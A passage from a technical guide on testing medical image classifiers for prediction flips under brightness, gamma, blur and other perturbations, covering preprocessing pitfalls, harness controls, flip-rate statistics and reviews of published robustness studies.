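When pixel values are clipped before min-max scaling, the scaling can cancel a decrease in brightness but only part of an increase. Suppose an image has values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Multiplying them by 0.9 clips nothing, so the scaling cancels the change. Multiplying them by 1.1 raises the brightest value to 1.1, which is clipped to 1, and after scaling the middle pixel is 0.56 instead of 0.50. If the classifier changes its prediction on brighter variants but never on darker ones, clipping may be the cause.

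Min-max scaling can also turn a tiny change into a large one. If one extra pixel in the first example has the value 1, perhaps because of a metal marker, the whole picture darkens after scaling, and the pixel at 0.4 scales to 0.25 instead of 0.50.

Histogram equalisation cancels even more, including nearly all of a gamma change. It replaces each grey with a value based on the share of pixels that are as dark or darker. Gamma changes the greys but not their order, so these shares stay the same. Small differences remain where rounding to 8 bits has merged neighbouring greys.

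*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) normalises its chest radiographs twice. It first applies min-max scaling to each image, converts the result to 8 bits and resizes it to 224 × 224. Later it subtracts a fixed mean (0.485 for the first colour channel) and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.229). The min-max step cancels a contrast reduction made to the DICOM file, but the fixed normalisation does not cancel a reduction by the same factor made to the 8-bit image. In that case, a grey of 0.40 becomes 0.42, and the model receives −0.28 instead of −0.37. Two testers who reduce the contrast at these different points could therefore report different flip rates for the same model and the same setting.

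These steps are common in work on chest radiographs. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) also scales each image by its own minimum and maximum. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (2024), Johnson, Lungren and colleagues describe converting 377,110 radiographs from DICOM to JPEG for one of the main public datasets. They applied min-max scaling, inverted the greys where necessary, equalised the histogram and compressed the result at quality 95.

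The table shows what happens to a change made in the DICOM file, before any of these steps.

| Change to the DICOM file | *MSK-LLaVA* | *On Cross-Validation* | *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window in the header | Reaches the model | Ignored | Ignored |
| Contrast, without clipping | Reaches the model | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Gamma | Reaches the model | Reaches the model | Cancelled, apart from rounding |
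| Blur | Reaches the model | Reaches the model | Reaches the model |

### Two explanations for zero flips

If no decision flips under a contrast change because normalisation cancelled it, the result means different things depending on whose normalisation it was.

If the deployed product normalises each image in the same way, that step protects it from such differences between X-ray machines. The report should list the result as "cancelled by preprocessing" instead of giving a flip rate of 0%, because the network's predictions might flip often if a later software version dropped the normalisation.

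If the test harness (the software that runs the test) normalises each image but the deployed product does not, normalisation removes the change in brightness or contrast before the image reaches the classifier. The classifier may then pass the test but change its prediction on an underexposed radiograph in use. If the product does normalise each image and the harness changes the contrast after that step, the test can raise false alarms, because the product would never show those prediction changes for the same contrast difference between machines.

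The safest approach is to run the complete deployed pipeline on the perturbed images. *EMFE* (2026), a study of malaria detection in images of blood cells, passed every perturbed image through its unmodified pipeline, including the colour normalisation. If the tester has to rebuild the pipeline, they can check for differences by feeding the same unperturbed files to both versions and comparing the resulting tensors.

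### Two perturbations that did nothing

Kalita and Singh measured how much each perturbation changed the images at the network's input and found that their 2° rotation left the retinal scans unchanged. They had rotated the scans before enlarging them. At 224 × 224 pixels, the same rotation would have shifted the outer pixels by almost 4 pixels. Everyday photographs of 32 × 32 pixels were just large enough for the rotation to change them, and it flipped 9.8% of the predictions on them.

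Including the rotation, which did not change the image, lowers the average flip rate. The four convolutional networks changed their predictions for an average of 7.7% of the retinal scans across all six perturbations, but 9.3% across the five without the rotation.

The other case comes from tests of language models. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own software for perturbing multiple-choice questions. One perturbation changed the style of the labels on the answer options. The code that first wrote out the questions used the new style, but the scoring code wrote them out again in the old style. A comparison of the questions as first written out found that only 0.2% were unchanged on TruthfulQA and 1.8% on BBQ, but when the models were scored, 100% were unchanged on both benchmarks.

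While repairing this, they introduced another fault. The new scoring code looked for two specific words among the model's 50 most likely next words, but on most questions neither was there. The program defaulted to the same answer whenever this happened, so changes in format and wording had a measured effect of exactly zero. They noticed only when they inspected the raw probabilities. The old and repaired software gave different verdicts for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

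Li and colleagues propose six checks, most of which carry over to images.

| Check | Rule for language benchmarks | Use in an image flip test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the scorer | Under 20% no-ops where the model is scored; at least 95% of written answers readable by the software | Compare tensors at the model's input and explain every no-op |
| Better than guessing | Unperturbed score at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline | Also compare accuracy on unperturbed images with the developer's figure |
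| Measurable effect | Average change of at least 0.02 before dividing by it | Omit, because a stable classifier may have no flips |
| Paired uncertainty | Keep each question together with its variants when resampling | Keep each image together with its variants |
| Stated expectation | Say whether the change should alter the answer | Say that it should not |
| Tested repairs | Inspect raw outputs after each fix and add a test that fails on the old fault | The same |

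The 20% limit is a practical choice but too generous for images, because a gamma of 1.25 should alter every image that contains any grey. The evidence behind the checks comes from only two models and five benchmarks. No result could have passed all six checks, because the last two were still proposals. These weaknesses do not affect the demonstration of the no-op, which compares the text before and after the change.

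### Running the test with controls

The procedure below runs each unperturbed image twice and then compares every variant with it at the model's input.

```
variants = [identity, gamma 0.80, gamma 1.25, ..., shuffled]

for image in test_set:
    t0 = preprocess(image)
    s0 = model(t0)
    s1 = model(preprocess(image))
    log(image.id, "unperturbed", s0, s1)

    for v in variants:
        t = preprocess(image, inserting v at v.stage)
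        d = largest absolute difference between t and t0
        s = model(t)
        flip = (s > operating_point) != (s0 > operating_point)
        log(image.id, v.family, v.parameters, v.stage, d, s, flip)

log(operating_point, software versions, hardware, batch size)
```

If s0 and s1 differ, the tester should find the cause before looking at any flips. The recorded software versions should include the version of the library that decodes the files. Logging the scores as well as the flips lets others recount the flips at another operating point.

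The identity variant passes through the perturbation code with a setting that should change nothing, such as a gamma of 1. If d is not zero, the harness is altering the images, perhaps by saving them as JPEG files or rounding 12-bit values to 8 bits. The code must not simply return the original image when gamma is 1, because the control would then skip the steps it is supposed to check.

The shuffled variant deliberately destroys the picture by putting the image's pixels in a random order with a fixed seed. Shuffling keeps every grey value, whereas a plain grey image would make min-max scaling divide by zero. The flip rate need not be 100%. For example, if the classifier labels 300 of 1,000 unperturbed images positive and every shuffled image negative, 30% flip. If none flip, the harness may be loading the original files or reusing saved scores. The test set must contain both images that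 the classifier labels positive and images that it labels negative. Otherwise, a classifier that gives every shuffled image the same label could produce no flips.

For the ordinary variants, the tester should compare d with the change expected from the formula. A gamma of 1.25 moves mid-greys by about 20 levels on an 8-bit scale. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.229, one level corresponds to 0.017 in the tensor, so d should be around 0.34. A value of 0.017 would mean that some step had cancelled nearly all the change.

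If a commercial product doesn't give access to its tensors, the tester can still use its scores to detect a perturbation that never reaches the model. If an unclipped contrast change leaves every score identical to the last digit but a gamma change does not, the product probably rescales each image using that image's own pixel values. Identical scores are weaker evidence if the product reports only whole percentages. In that case, the tester can repeat the check with a much stronger setting, which doesn't have to preserve the label because it only tests whether the change reaches the model.

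## Counting flips and estimating their uncertainty

A test run produces a score and a decision for each image and each of its variants. From the same log, one tester could correctly report that a classifier lost 1 percentage point of accuracy, and another that 18% of the images flipped, because they use different measures.

### The measures

In the formulas below, n is the number of images, d_i(0) is the decision on unperturbed image i, and d_i(v) is the decision on its variant v. The corresponding scores are p_i(0) and p_i(v). The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

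| Measure | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (1/n) Σ 1[d_i(v) ≠ d_i(0)] | Effect of one family at one severity level |
| Any-flip rate | (1/n) Σ 1[d_i(v) ≠ d_i(0) for at least one v in the set] | Share of images that flip somewhere in a stated set of variants |
| Severity at first flip | Lowest level s at which d_i(s) ≠ d_i(0) | How much change each image tolerates |
| Flips by direction | Separate counts for each kind of change | Likely effect on patients |
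| Mean score change | (1/n) Σ (p_i(v) − p_i(0)) | Shifts too small to cause many flips |

In an invented example, a classifier decides whether each of 1,000 radiographs shows an effusion, and it is right on 900. The tester then runs the classifier on four gamma variants of each radiograph.

| Gamma | Flips | Flip rate | First flips in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 70 | 7.0% | 34 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 4.0% | 40 |
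| 1.25 | 60 | 6.0% | 60 |
| 1.56 | 110 | 11.0% | 58 |

Darkening flipped 60 + 58 = 118 images at one or both levels. Eight of the images that flipped at 1.25 returned to their original decision at 1.56, so the flip rate at 1.56 is 11.0% rather than 11.8%. Brightening flipped 74 images, 12 of which also flipped under darkening. The any-flip rate over the four variants is therefore (118 + 74 − 12) / 1,000 = 18.0%.

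The severity at first flip has no meaningful average here. In the darkening direction, 882 images never flipped, so the tester knows only that any flip threshold they have lies beyond gamma 1.56. The tester can instead report the cumulative share of images that had flipped by each severity, which was 6.0% at gamma 1.25 and 11.8% at 1.56.

The mean score change uses every image, so it can reveal a shift that causes few flips. Rises and falls cancel in this mean, so the tester should also report the mean absolute change. The size of a change also depends on the scale used. Drops from 0.98 to 0.94 and from 0.52 to 0.48 are equal in score, but the logit falls by 1.14 in the first case and by 0.16 in the second. Comparing score changes between models is risky because a score of 0.9 may mean different things for different models. Hendrycks and Dietterich left predicted probabilities out of their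 measures for this reason.

### Flips by direction

Of the 60 flips at gamma 1.25, 35 went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. The classifier is now right on 900 − 35 + 25 = 890 images. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 89%, while 6% of the decisions have changed.

Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, a study of models that answer questions about everyday pictures, set out the arithmetic for tasks with two possible answers:

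flips = (right to wrong) + (wrong to right)

change in number correct = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

If a publication gives only the flip rate and the change in accuracy, a reader can use these equations to calculate how many answers flipped in each direction. In the example, (60 + 10) / 2 = 35 images went from right to wrong. When Qiao and colleagues reordered the pieces their model divides an image into, 4 of 64 answers changed but accuracy stayed the same, so two answers must have become wrong and two right. The equations fail with more than two classes, because a wrong answer can change into a different wrong answer.

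The 35 losses and 25 corrections also need different denominators. The classifier lost 35 of its 900 right answers (3.9%) and corrected 25 of its 100 wrong ones (25%). A weak classifier has more errors to correct, which can make its flips look beneficial. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, reversing the order of the slices in one type of MRI scan changed 13 of GPT-5.4's 90 diagnoses, and 10 of the changes produced the right answer. But the model had been right on only 47 scans before the reversal. It lost 3 of those 47 (6.4%) and gained 10 of the other 43 (23%). The study also allowed the answer "unsure" and counted a change to it as a flip. Such flips should be counted separately, because the model has withdrawn its diagnosis rather than reversed it.

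Counting positive-to-negative and negative-to-positive flips separately requires no labels and shows whether a perturbation pushes decisions one way. With labels, the tester can also see whether flips in each direction correct errors or introduce them. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 radiographs show an effusion.

| Radiographs | Right at baseline | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right at gamma 1.25 |
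|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with effusion | 260 | 30 | 3 | 233 |
| 700 without | 640 | 5 | 22 | 657 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 35 | 25 | 890 |

In total, 52 decisions changed from positive to negative and 8 from negative to positive. The classifier now detects 77.7% of the effusions, down from 86.7%. Fewer false alarms offset most of this loss in the accuracy figure, but 30 patients have effusions that the classifier detected before and now misses.

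A published study found a similar gap between flips and accuracy. *Structured Visual Evidence Decomposition for Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Screening of Obstructive Sleep Apnea-Hypopnea* (Zhan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that screens for sleep apnoea using a photograph of the face and a clinical profile. Blurring the photographs flipped the result for 63 of 642 subjects (9.8%), but accuracy and sensitivity changed little.

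Accuracy was a poor measure for this group because 584 of the 642 subjects had the condition. The system's accuracy was 88.5%, while calling everyone positive would have scored 91.0%. The system originally called only 44 people negative, so at least 19 of the 63 flips were from positive to negative. Shuffling the images, which is not a label-preserving change, also flipped 63 results, so a flip count alone is not enough to establish that a perturbation was harmless.

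### An interval for the flip rate and a test of the accuracy change

The 1,000 radiographs are a sample, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different flip rate. For an observed rate p, the Wilson 95% interval is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 60 flips in 1,000 images it runs from 4.7% to 7.6%. The so-called exact method gives 4.6% to 7.7%, and either will do. The interval describes how often this perturbation changes this classifier's decisions on images like these. It says nothing about whether the changes are for the better.

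McNemar's test covers that second question. It uses only the images on which the classifier was right once and wrong once. If the perturbation had no overall effect on accuracy, the 60 flips would fall into the two directions like 60 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

(35 − 25)² / (35 + 25) = 1.67

which corresponds to p = 0.20, or 0.25 if the tester calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly. A split at least this uneven would thus occur about a quarter of the time by chance. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5.

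A high p-value in McNemar's test is not evidence of stability. Fifty flips in each direction would give p = 1 even though 10% of the decisions changed. The pooled test can also miss harm to one group. Among the radiographs with an effusion, there are 30 flips in one direction and 3 in the other, and the exact p-value is about 0.000001.

The same test can compare two classifiers' flip rates on the same images by counting the images on which only one classifier's answer flipped. In the MRI study of 90 scans, slice reversal flipped only GPT-5.4's answer on 5 scans and only the answer of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, on 36. MedGemma's flip rate was 34.4 percentage points higher, with an interval of 22.2 to 46.7, so the sample was large enough to distinguish the two models.

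These calculations assume independent images, and violating that assumption can change the conclusion. In *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a study of models that locate items on computer screens, a change of visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, 378 for the worse and 320 for the better. McNemar's test on those totals gives p = 0.03, yet the study reports that the net change in accuracy was not distinguishable from zero. The results probably disagree because the totals pool several models and types of question, so the 4,680 predictions are not independent.

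### Resampling by patient

Medical test sets often contain several images of one patient. If one radiograph flips, the next one of the same chest is more likely to flip too, so 1,000 images from 400 patients carry less information than 1,000 images from 1,000 patients. A bootstrap that draws patients instead of images takes this into account:

1. Draw 400 patients at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
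2. Include all images of each drawn patient, together with their unperturbed decisions and all their variants.
3. Recalculate the flip rate, the accuracy change and any other measure.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each measure as its 95% interval.

Step 2 keeps the comparison paired. If the tester drew the originals and the variants separately, differences between patients would outweigh the effect of the perturbation. To compare two classifiers, the tester calculates both flip rates on each draw and records their difference.

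The width of the interval depends on how similar a patient's images are. With an average of 2.5 images per patient and a correlation of 0.3 between flips from the same patient, the variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (2.5 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.45. The interval for the 6% flip rate then widens to about 4.2% to 7.8%, the same as for a test with 690 independent images.

Qiao and colleagues applied this method to 192 questions about 32 pictures, resampling pictures instead of questions. Reordering the picture pieces changed accuracy by −0.17 points on average, with an interval of −3.47 to 3.30. For perturbations with a random element, they averaged each question's results over the seeds before resampling, so that three seeds did not count as three times as much data.

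The bootstrap fails when there are no flips, because every draw then gives 0% and the interval has no width. In that case the tester can use the 3/n rule, where n is the number of patients. With no flips in 400 patients, the upper limit for the share of patients with at least one flip is about 0.75%.

### Several findings and subgroups

If a classifier reports several findings, the tester should count flips separately for each finding, using that finding's operating point. The operating points must match those of the deployed product and stay the same for every variant. In another invented example, a classifier reads 1,000 radiographs for two findings.

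| Finding | Positive at baseline | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Flip rate | Share of positives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 150 | 18 | 6 | 2.4% | 12% |
| Collapsed lung | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.6% | 25% |

Collapsed lung has the lower flip rate only because it is rare. The perturbation removed a quarter of its positive results, and the average flip rate of 1.5% over the two findings does not show this loss.

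Some testers count an image as flipped if any of its findings changes. The share of images flipped under this rule rises with the number of findings the classifier reports. If 14 findings each flip independently on 2% of images, 1 − 0.98^14 ≈ 25% of images have at least one flip. This rate is useful when any change would alter the patient's care, but testers can't use it to compare a classifier that reports 14 findings with one that reports 5.

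The tester should also break down the results by age, sex, skin tone, scanner and any other factor that could plausibly matter. Small groups give wide intervals. Three flips among 50 patients is again 6%, but the interval runs from 2.1% to 16.2%. To claim that two groups differ, the tester needs an interval for the difference between their flip rates. Accuracy can fall significantly in one group and not in the other simply because the first group was larger, so that pattern is not enough to support the claim.

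Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. Testing 14 findings at four gamma levels means 56 tests, of which about three would fall below p = 0.05 by chance if the perturbations had no effect on accuracy. Dividing the threshold by 56, to about 0.0009, guards against these false alarms. Alternatively, the tester can name a few main comparisons in advance and treat the other results as tentative until checking them on new images.

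### Why the any-flip rate needs the number of variants

Adding a variant to a test can raise the any-flip rate but never lower it. The rate is at least the highest single-variant flip rate and at most the sum of the single-variant rates. In the gamma example, these limits are 11% and 28%, and the actual rate is 18.0%. If the tester had run only gammas of 0.80 and 1.25, the same classifier's any-flip rate could not have exceeded 10%. The rate is therefore meaningful only when reported with the number of variants and their settings, as in "18.0% over four gamma variants" followed by the gamma values. Repeated random draws inflate the rate in the same way.

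*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports both per-variant and per-image flip rates for a small vision-language model answering multiple-choice questions about everyday images. Across all perturbations, 7.9% of variants changed the answer, but 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer.

| Perturbation | Flip rate per variant | Any-flip rate |
|---|---|---|
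| Shifting the picture | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Scaling | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Misleading text on the picture | 19.2% | 23.9% |

Shifting and rotation have similar any-flip rates, but a single rotation was about twice as likely as a single shift to change the answer. Scaling has the lowest any-flip rate of the four, but a single scaling changed more answers than a single shift. Scaling's any-flip and per-variant rates are equal, as they would be if each image had only one scaled variant. The 37.6% also includes the misleading text, which contained a suggested answer and so was not a neutral change to the image.

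### ImageNet-P's flip probability

For m ImageNet-P sequences of k frames each, Hendrycks and Dietterich define the flip probability as

FP = (1 / (m(k − 1))) × Σ 1[f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1})]

where the sum covers every frame x_j after the first in every sequence. For noise, the clean image x_1 takes the place of x_{j−1}.

Comparing each frame with the previous one can give a very different result from comparing it with the original image. Suppose the decision changes at frame 11 of a 31-frame sequence and stays changed. Only 1 of the 30 steps contains a change, so the flip probability is 3.3%, but the decision differs from the original on 21 of the 30 altered frames (70%). If the decision alternates at every frame, the flip probability is 100%, but only half of the altered frames get a different decision from the original. The frame-by-frame measure suits video, such as ultrasound or endoscopy,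 where a flickering result is a fault in itself. For separate radiographs, comparison with the original image is more relevant.

They also defined a distance between lists of the five most likely classes, which grows when classes change rank or drop off the list. A similar measure could suit a dermatology product that shows a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

In 2021, Xu and colleagues reported flip probabilities of 9.52% for melanoma, 12.36% for diabetic eye disease and 38.09% for chest radiographs. In their table, they give the last figure as the chest model's overall result, but in their text they attribute it to the sequences that changed the image's scale. The chest model also has outputs for 14 findings. If a change in any of them counted as a flip, and the findings changed independently, a rate of 3.4% per finding could produce 38.09%. The reported figures therefore do not show that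 the chest model was four times as unstable as the melanoma model.

### One score for a whole test suite

A suite with several families and severity levels produces dozens of flip rates, and it is tempting to average them. *TestifAI* does this with accuracy. Each test in its suite is one combination of perturbations and severity levels, with a score r equal to the share of images the model classifies correctly. The suite's score is the plain average:

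R = (1/N) × Σ r

where N is the number of tests. For the radiographs at gamma 1.25, r would be 0.89. A classifier with 10 flips from right to wrong and none in the other direction would also score 0.89, so the other 50 flips leave no trace.

The average also depends on how many tests of each kind the suite contains. Three perturbations with severity levels from 0 to 5 give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, of which 15 apply one perturbation and 125 apply all three. The plain average therefore mostly reflects triple combinations, even if clinics rarely encounter them.

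A classifier can have a good average score and still perform very badly in one region. If it scores 0.95 on seven eighths of the perturbation combinations and 0.55 on the remaining eighth, where all three perturbations are strong, its average is still 0.90. TestifAI partly addresses this by letting users request the score for one region, such as all tests with blur above level 2.

To save computing time, TestifAI runs only the tests with at most two perturbations and trains a second model on the results to predict the outcomes for combinations of three. In trials on non-medical tasks such as recognising digits and traffic signs, the prediction for the region where all three perturbations were strong was off by as much as 10.9 percentage points. That error is too large for judging a classifier whose flip rate is 6%, so a medical tester should run the important combinations directly.

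Testers should report the worst flip rate in the suite alongside any average, but picking the highest of many results biases the estimate upward. If 20 independent tests each used 1,000 images and had a true flip rate of 6%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 7.4%. The tester can correct for this by measuring the worst combination again on images that were not used to select it.

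## What published tests on medical classifiers found

Published tests of medical classifiers rarely report how many predictions flipped. Most give accuracy or AUC before and after an image change, and they differ so much in images, settings and measures that ranking classifiers across studies would mean little. Comparisons within a study are safer, because the same images went through the same model twice. Some published figures are detailed enough to calculate a minimum number of flips.

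### Two early studies

*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, the melanoma study by Young and colleagues, found that rotation, mirroring and changes in brightness and contrast altered the classification of 16 of 101 lesions from a teledermatology service for veterans (15.8%, 95% interval 10% to 24%). The share ranged from 6.5% to 22% across all the test sets.

These rates count every lesion whose classification flipped under at least one transformation. A single transformation typically had a small effect on the score, moving the predicted probability of melanoma by a median of 1.4 percentage points across three of the test sets. Lesions that flipped under one transformation often flipped under others too, so the flips were concentrated in some of the lesions.

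The study also compared the software transformations with repeat photographs of the same lesion, which most later studies did not do. Clinics often photograph a lesion several times, and the teledermatology set had repeats for 79 lesions. For 24 of them (30%, with an interval of 21% to 41%), the model's decision depended on which photograph it received. Changing the photograph thus changed decisions at least as often as the software transformations did. But the repeats differed in angle and magnification, and some were taken through a dermoscope and others without one, so 30% is too high an estimate for two photographs of the same view.

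Two years later, Islam and colleagues used much larger test sets: 38,240 chest radiographs from the same dataset as the training images, about 55,000 from a second dataset, and about 21,000 skin images. They compared two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and two transformers, which compare patches from across the image. They present results for only nine of their 30 combinations of perturbation family and severity level.

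On unperturbed radiographs from the first dataset, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer detected effusion about equally well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 in every racial group and both sexes. Under perturbation, the AUCs mostly held steady, but the convolutional network's true and false positive rates at the same threshold changed much more than the transformer's.

Pretraining accounts for at least part of the transformer's advantage. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. When the researchers trained the transformer from random weights instead, it was much less stable, although its AUC on the unperturbed radiographs fell by no more than 0.02. The skin results are harder to interpret because the transformer was better from the start. In patients over 59, for example, its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the convolutional network, so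 it may have been more stable simply because its decisions had wider margins.

The shifts also differed between patient groups, including Black patients, who were underrepresented in the data. Training on images with altered gamma, contrast and brightness made the convolutional network more stable, but for some networks it worsened the results for female patients. The study presents these differences mostly as charts, without flip counts or confidence intervals, so readers can't judge which differences are larger than chance would explain.

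### Chest radiographs in 2026

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares current systems from a public competition. Twenty-one teams submitted complete predictions, and the organisers published results for six classifiers, each covering 30 findings and tested on 1,400 radiographs labelled by radiologists. The main measure was mean average precision (mAP). Average precision is high when the images with a finding score above those without it, and mAP is its mean over all findings. Like the AUC, mAP does not depend on an operating point.

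The organisers also made one altered copy of each radiograph. They enlarged or shrank it by 10%, shifted it by 10% of its width and height, and added noise with a probability of one half. They chose the directions and strengths at random, but only once, so every team's classifier received the same copies. The test did not include changes to brightness, contrast or gamma.

The best mAP fell from 0.585 to 0.529. The two 95% intervals overlap (0.540 to 0.621 and 0.469 to 0.579), but both figures come from the same 1,400 radiographs, so the right test of whether the fall is due to chance would be an interval for the paired difference. The winning classifier's average sensitivity over the 30 findings fell by about a third, from 0.296 to 0.194, and those intervals do not overlap. Its AUC fell only from 0.926 to 0.903.

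In Dong and colleagues' table, the F1 score fell proportionally more than mAP for five of the six teams. The winner's F1 score fell by 28% and its mAP by 10%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity at a fixed threshold, while mAP measures how well images are ranked. These results suggest, contrary to the paper's conclusion, that the perturbations did not mainly affect ranking.

Because each copy combines several changes, the results cannot show which of them harmed performance. A shift of 10% in both directions can also push the base of a lung, where small effusions collect, out of the picture. The organisers do not report asking radiologists whether the findings were still visible.

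Mansur and colleagues tested brightness and contrast separately. They used four encoders, which are networks that turn a radiograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. On top of each encoder, they trained a small classifier for 14 findings. The largest loss they highlight, an AUC drop of 0.12, came from a deliberate attack. The table lists attacks and ordinary changes separately, each at its highest setting.

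| Encoder | Unperturbed AUC | Brightness × 2.2 | Contrast × 2.5 | SPSA attack | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Both attacks use only the model's outputs. SPSA tries small random changes to find a direction that moves the embedding far from the original. The Boundary Attack starts with a change large enough to flip the prediction and then shrinks that change as much as possible while keeping the prediction flipped.

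The attacks hardly affected the first three encoders, which were trained on medical images, but brightness and contrast changes lowered their AUC by 0.04 to 0.11. I-JEPA, which was trained on everyday photographs, showed the opposite pattern. It was the least robust of the four when averaged over all the perturbations, including noise, but the most robust to brightness and contrast changes. The average would therefore mislead a hospital worried about exposure differences between its X-ray machines.

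The study has several weaknesses. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a classifier that starts at 0.58 has little room to fall. A plain linear classifier trained on I-JEPA's embeddings reached 0.75, which suggests that the classifier used for the main tests made poor use of the encoder. The highest brightness and contrast settings may also have obscured some of the findings in the images.

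Mansur and colleagues numbered their brightness and contrast factors from lowest to highest, so level 1 is a drastic reduction (a brightness factor of 0.3 or a contrast factor of 0.2) and the mildest changes are in the middle of the scale. They report as a surprise that the embeddings often changed most at the settings they called "mildest", which are at the low end. With separate scales for increases and decreases, the pattern would probably not have looked surprising.

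The Boundary Attack results also show why an AUC cannot replace a flip count. According to the study's description, the attack keeps only changes that flip the prediction, yet the AUCs of X-WIN and RadJEPA stayed at 0.63. Either the attack failed on most images or many predictions flipped without affecting the AUC, and the study reports no flip counts to show which.

### Missed fractures and false alarms

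The scaphoid fracture study by Lin and colleagues gives accuracy, precision and sensitivity for 43 altered versions of its test set, which is enough to calculate the number of errors of each kind. Of the 640 radiographs, 295 showed a fracture and 345 did not. On the unaltered images, the classifier found 269 of the fractures and wrongly reported a fracture in 25 of the other radiographs.

The changes in these two numbers give a minimum number of flips. After JPEG compression at strength 50, for example, the classifier found 241 fractures and raised 30 false alarms. At least 28 decisions must have changed among the fractures and at least 5 among the healthy bones, for a total of at least 33 flips. The true number may be higher because flips in opposite directions within a group cancel out.

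| Change | Accuracy | Fractures found (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) | Minimum flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 269 | 25 | – |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 90.3% | 266 | 33 | 11 (1.7%) |
| Blur, σ = 1 | 84.2% | 268 | 74 | 50 (7.8%) |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 76.3% | 268 | 125 | 101 (15.8%) |
| JPEG, strength 50 | 86.9% | 241 | 30 | 33 (5.2%) |
| JPEG, strength 90 | 76.6% | 269 | 124 | 99 (15.5%) |
| CLAHE, limit 1 | 88.8% | 245 | 22 | 27 (4.2%) |
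| CLAHE, limit 5 | 77.0% | 159 | 11 | 124 (19.4%) |
| Screenshot, 600 pixels wide | 78.1% | 260 | 105 | 89 (13.9%) |

CLAHE (contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation) increases contrast separately in each part of an image, and a set limit controls how large the increase can be. Some viewing software applies it to make radiographs easier to read.

The strongest CLAHE setting, the strongest compression and a blur of σ = 2 all reduced accuracy to about 77%, but the clinical consequences differ greatly. With the blur, the classifier found almost as many fractures as before but raised 100 more false alarms. With CLAHE, it missed 110 more fractures and raised fewer false alarms. A clinic might tolerate false alarms from a screening tool and do the extra scans, but if the tool missed fractures, patients would go home with a broken wrist.

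Stronger compression also changed the kind of error the classifier made. At strengths of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, it found 261, 249, 241, 241 and 269 fractures. Sensitivity first dropped, then recovered as false alarms multiplied. Accuracy fell at every step, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would miss this change.

Lin and colleagues did not have readers check the altered images. The blur cannot have caused the false alarms by hiding a fracture line, because those bones had no fracture. However, a reader may be unable to rule out a fracture in a strongly blurred image, so a fair flip test would need readers to assess images with that much blur. The CLAHE result is more worrying because CLAHE is meant to help human readers.

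The screenshots are the most realistic change in the study, because doctors in a hurry sometimes share a picture of the screen instead of the original file. Accuracy was lower for smaller screenshots: 86.3% at 900 × 1050 pixels and 82.8% at 550 × 780 pixels from the same viewer. Screenshots from a different viewer, at a width of 600 pixels, gave the 78.1% in the table. Shrinking the radiographs to that width without taking a screenshot gave 81.7%, so the viewer's display processing probably contributed to the loss.

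By comparison, small errors in position had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. The software first crops the wrist radiograph to the scaphoid, and moving the edges of this crop by 5% of its size reduced accuracy by 1.8 points. All the results come from one network and one hospital system.

### The missing test of CT windows

No published classification study appears to vary the CT window at test time and count how often the diagnosis changes, for example from "haemorrhage" to "no haemorrhage". The related CT research concerns segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or lesion. Østmo and colleagues varied the window while training models to outline liver tumours. Highton and colleagues compared liver models with and without a narrow window, but at test time they varied the noise, not the window.

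The nearest result for a classifier comes from radiographs. Lin and colleagues normally applied the display settings in the DICOM header and then stretched each image between its darkest and brightest values. They also tried ignoring the header and mapping the full 12-bit range, 0 to 4095, directly onto 0 to 255. With the scaphoid cropped at the same position, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.9%, or one fewer image classified correctly. When the software located the scaphoid again on the new images, the classifier got four fewer images right than with the usual processing. It found 269 fractures each time, and the extra errors were false alarms.

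The few decisions that changed were those where the scores for "fracture" and "no fracture" were already close. But the two methods produced nearly identical images, with an average SSIM of 0.99, so this was a very mild test. It is weak evidence about head CT, where a modest change of window can make blood and calcification equally white. Someone testing a CT classifier therefore has no published flip rate to compare with and should report the windows in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

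### Two models, two reactions to a 20% change

Two recent studies of ordinary photographs seem to contradict each other. *MultiDentNet* (Abdian, Javidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of networks whose combined output either sorts photographs of the mouth into five dental conditions or flags lesions that might be cancer.

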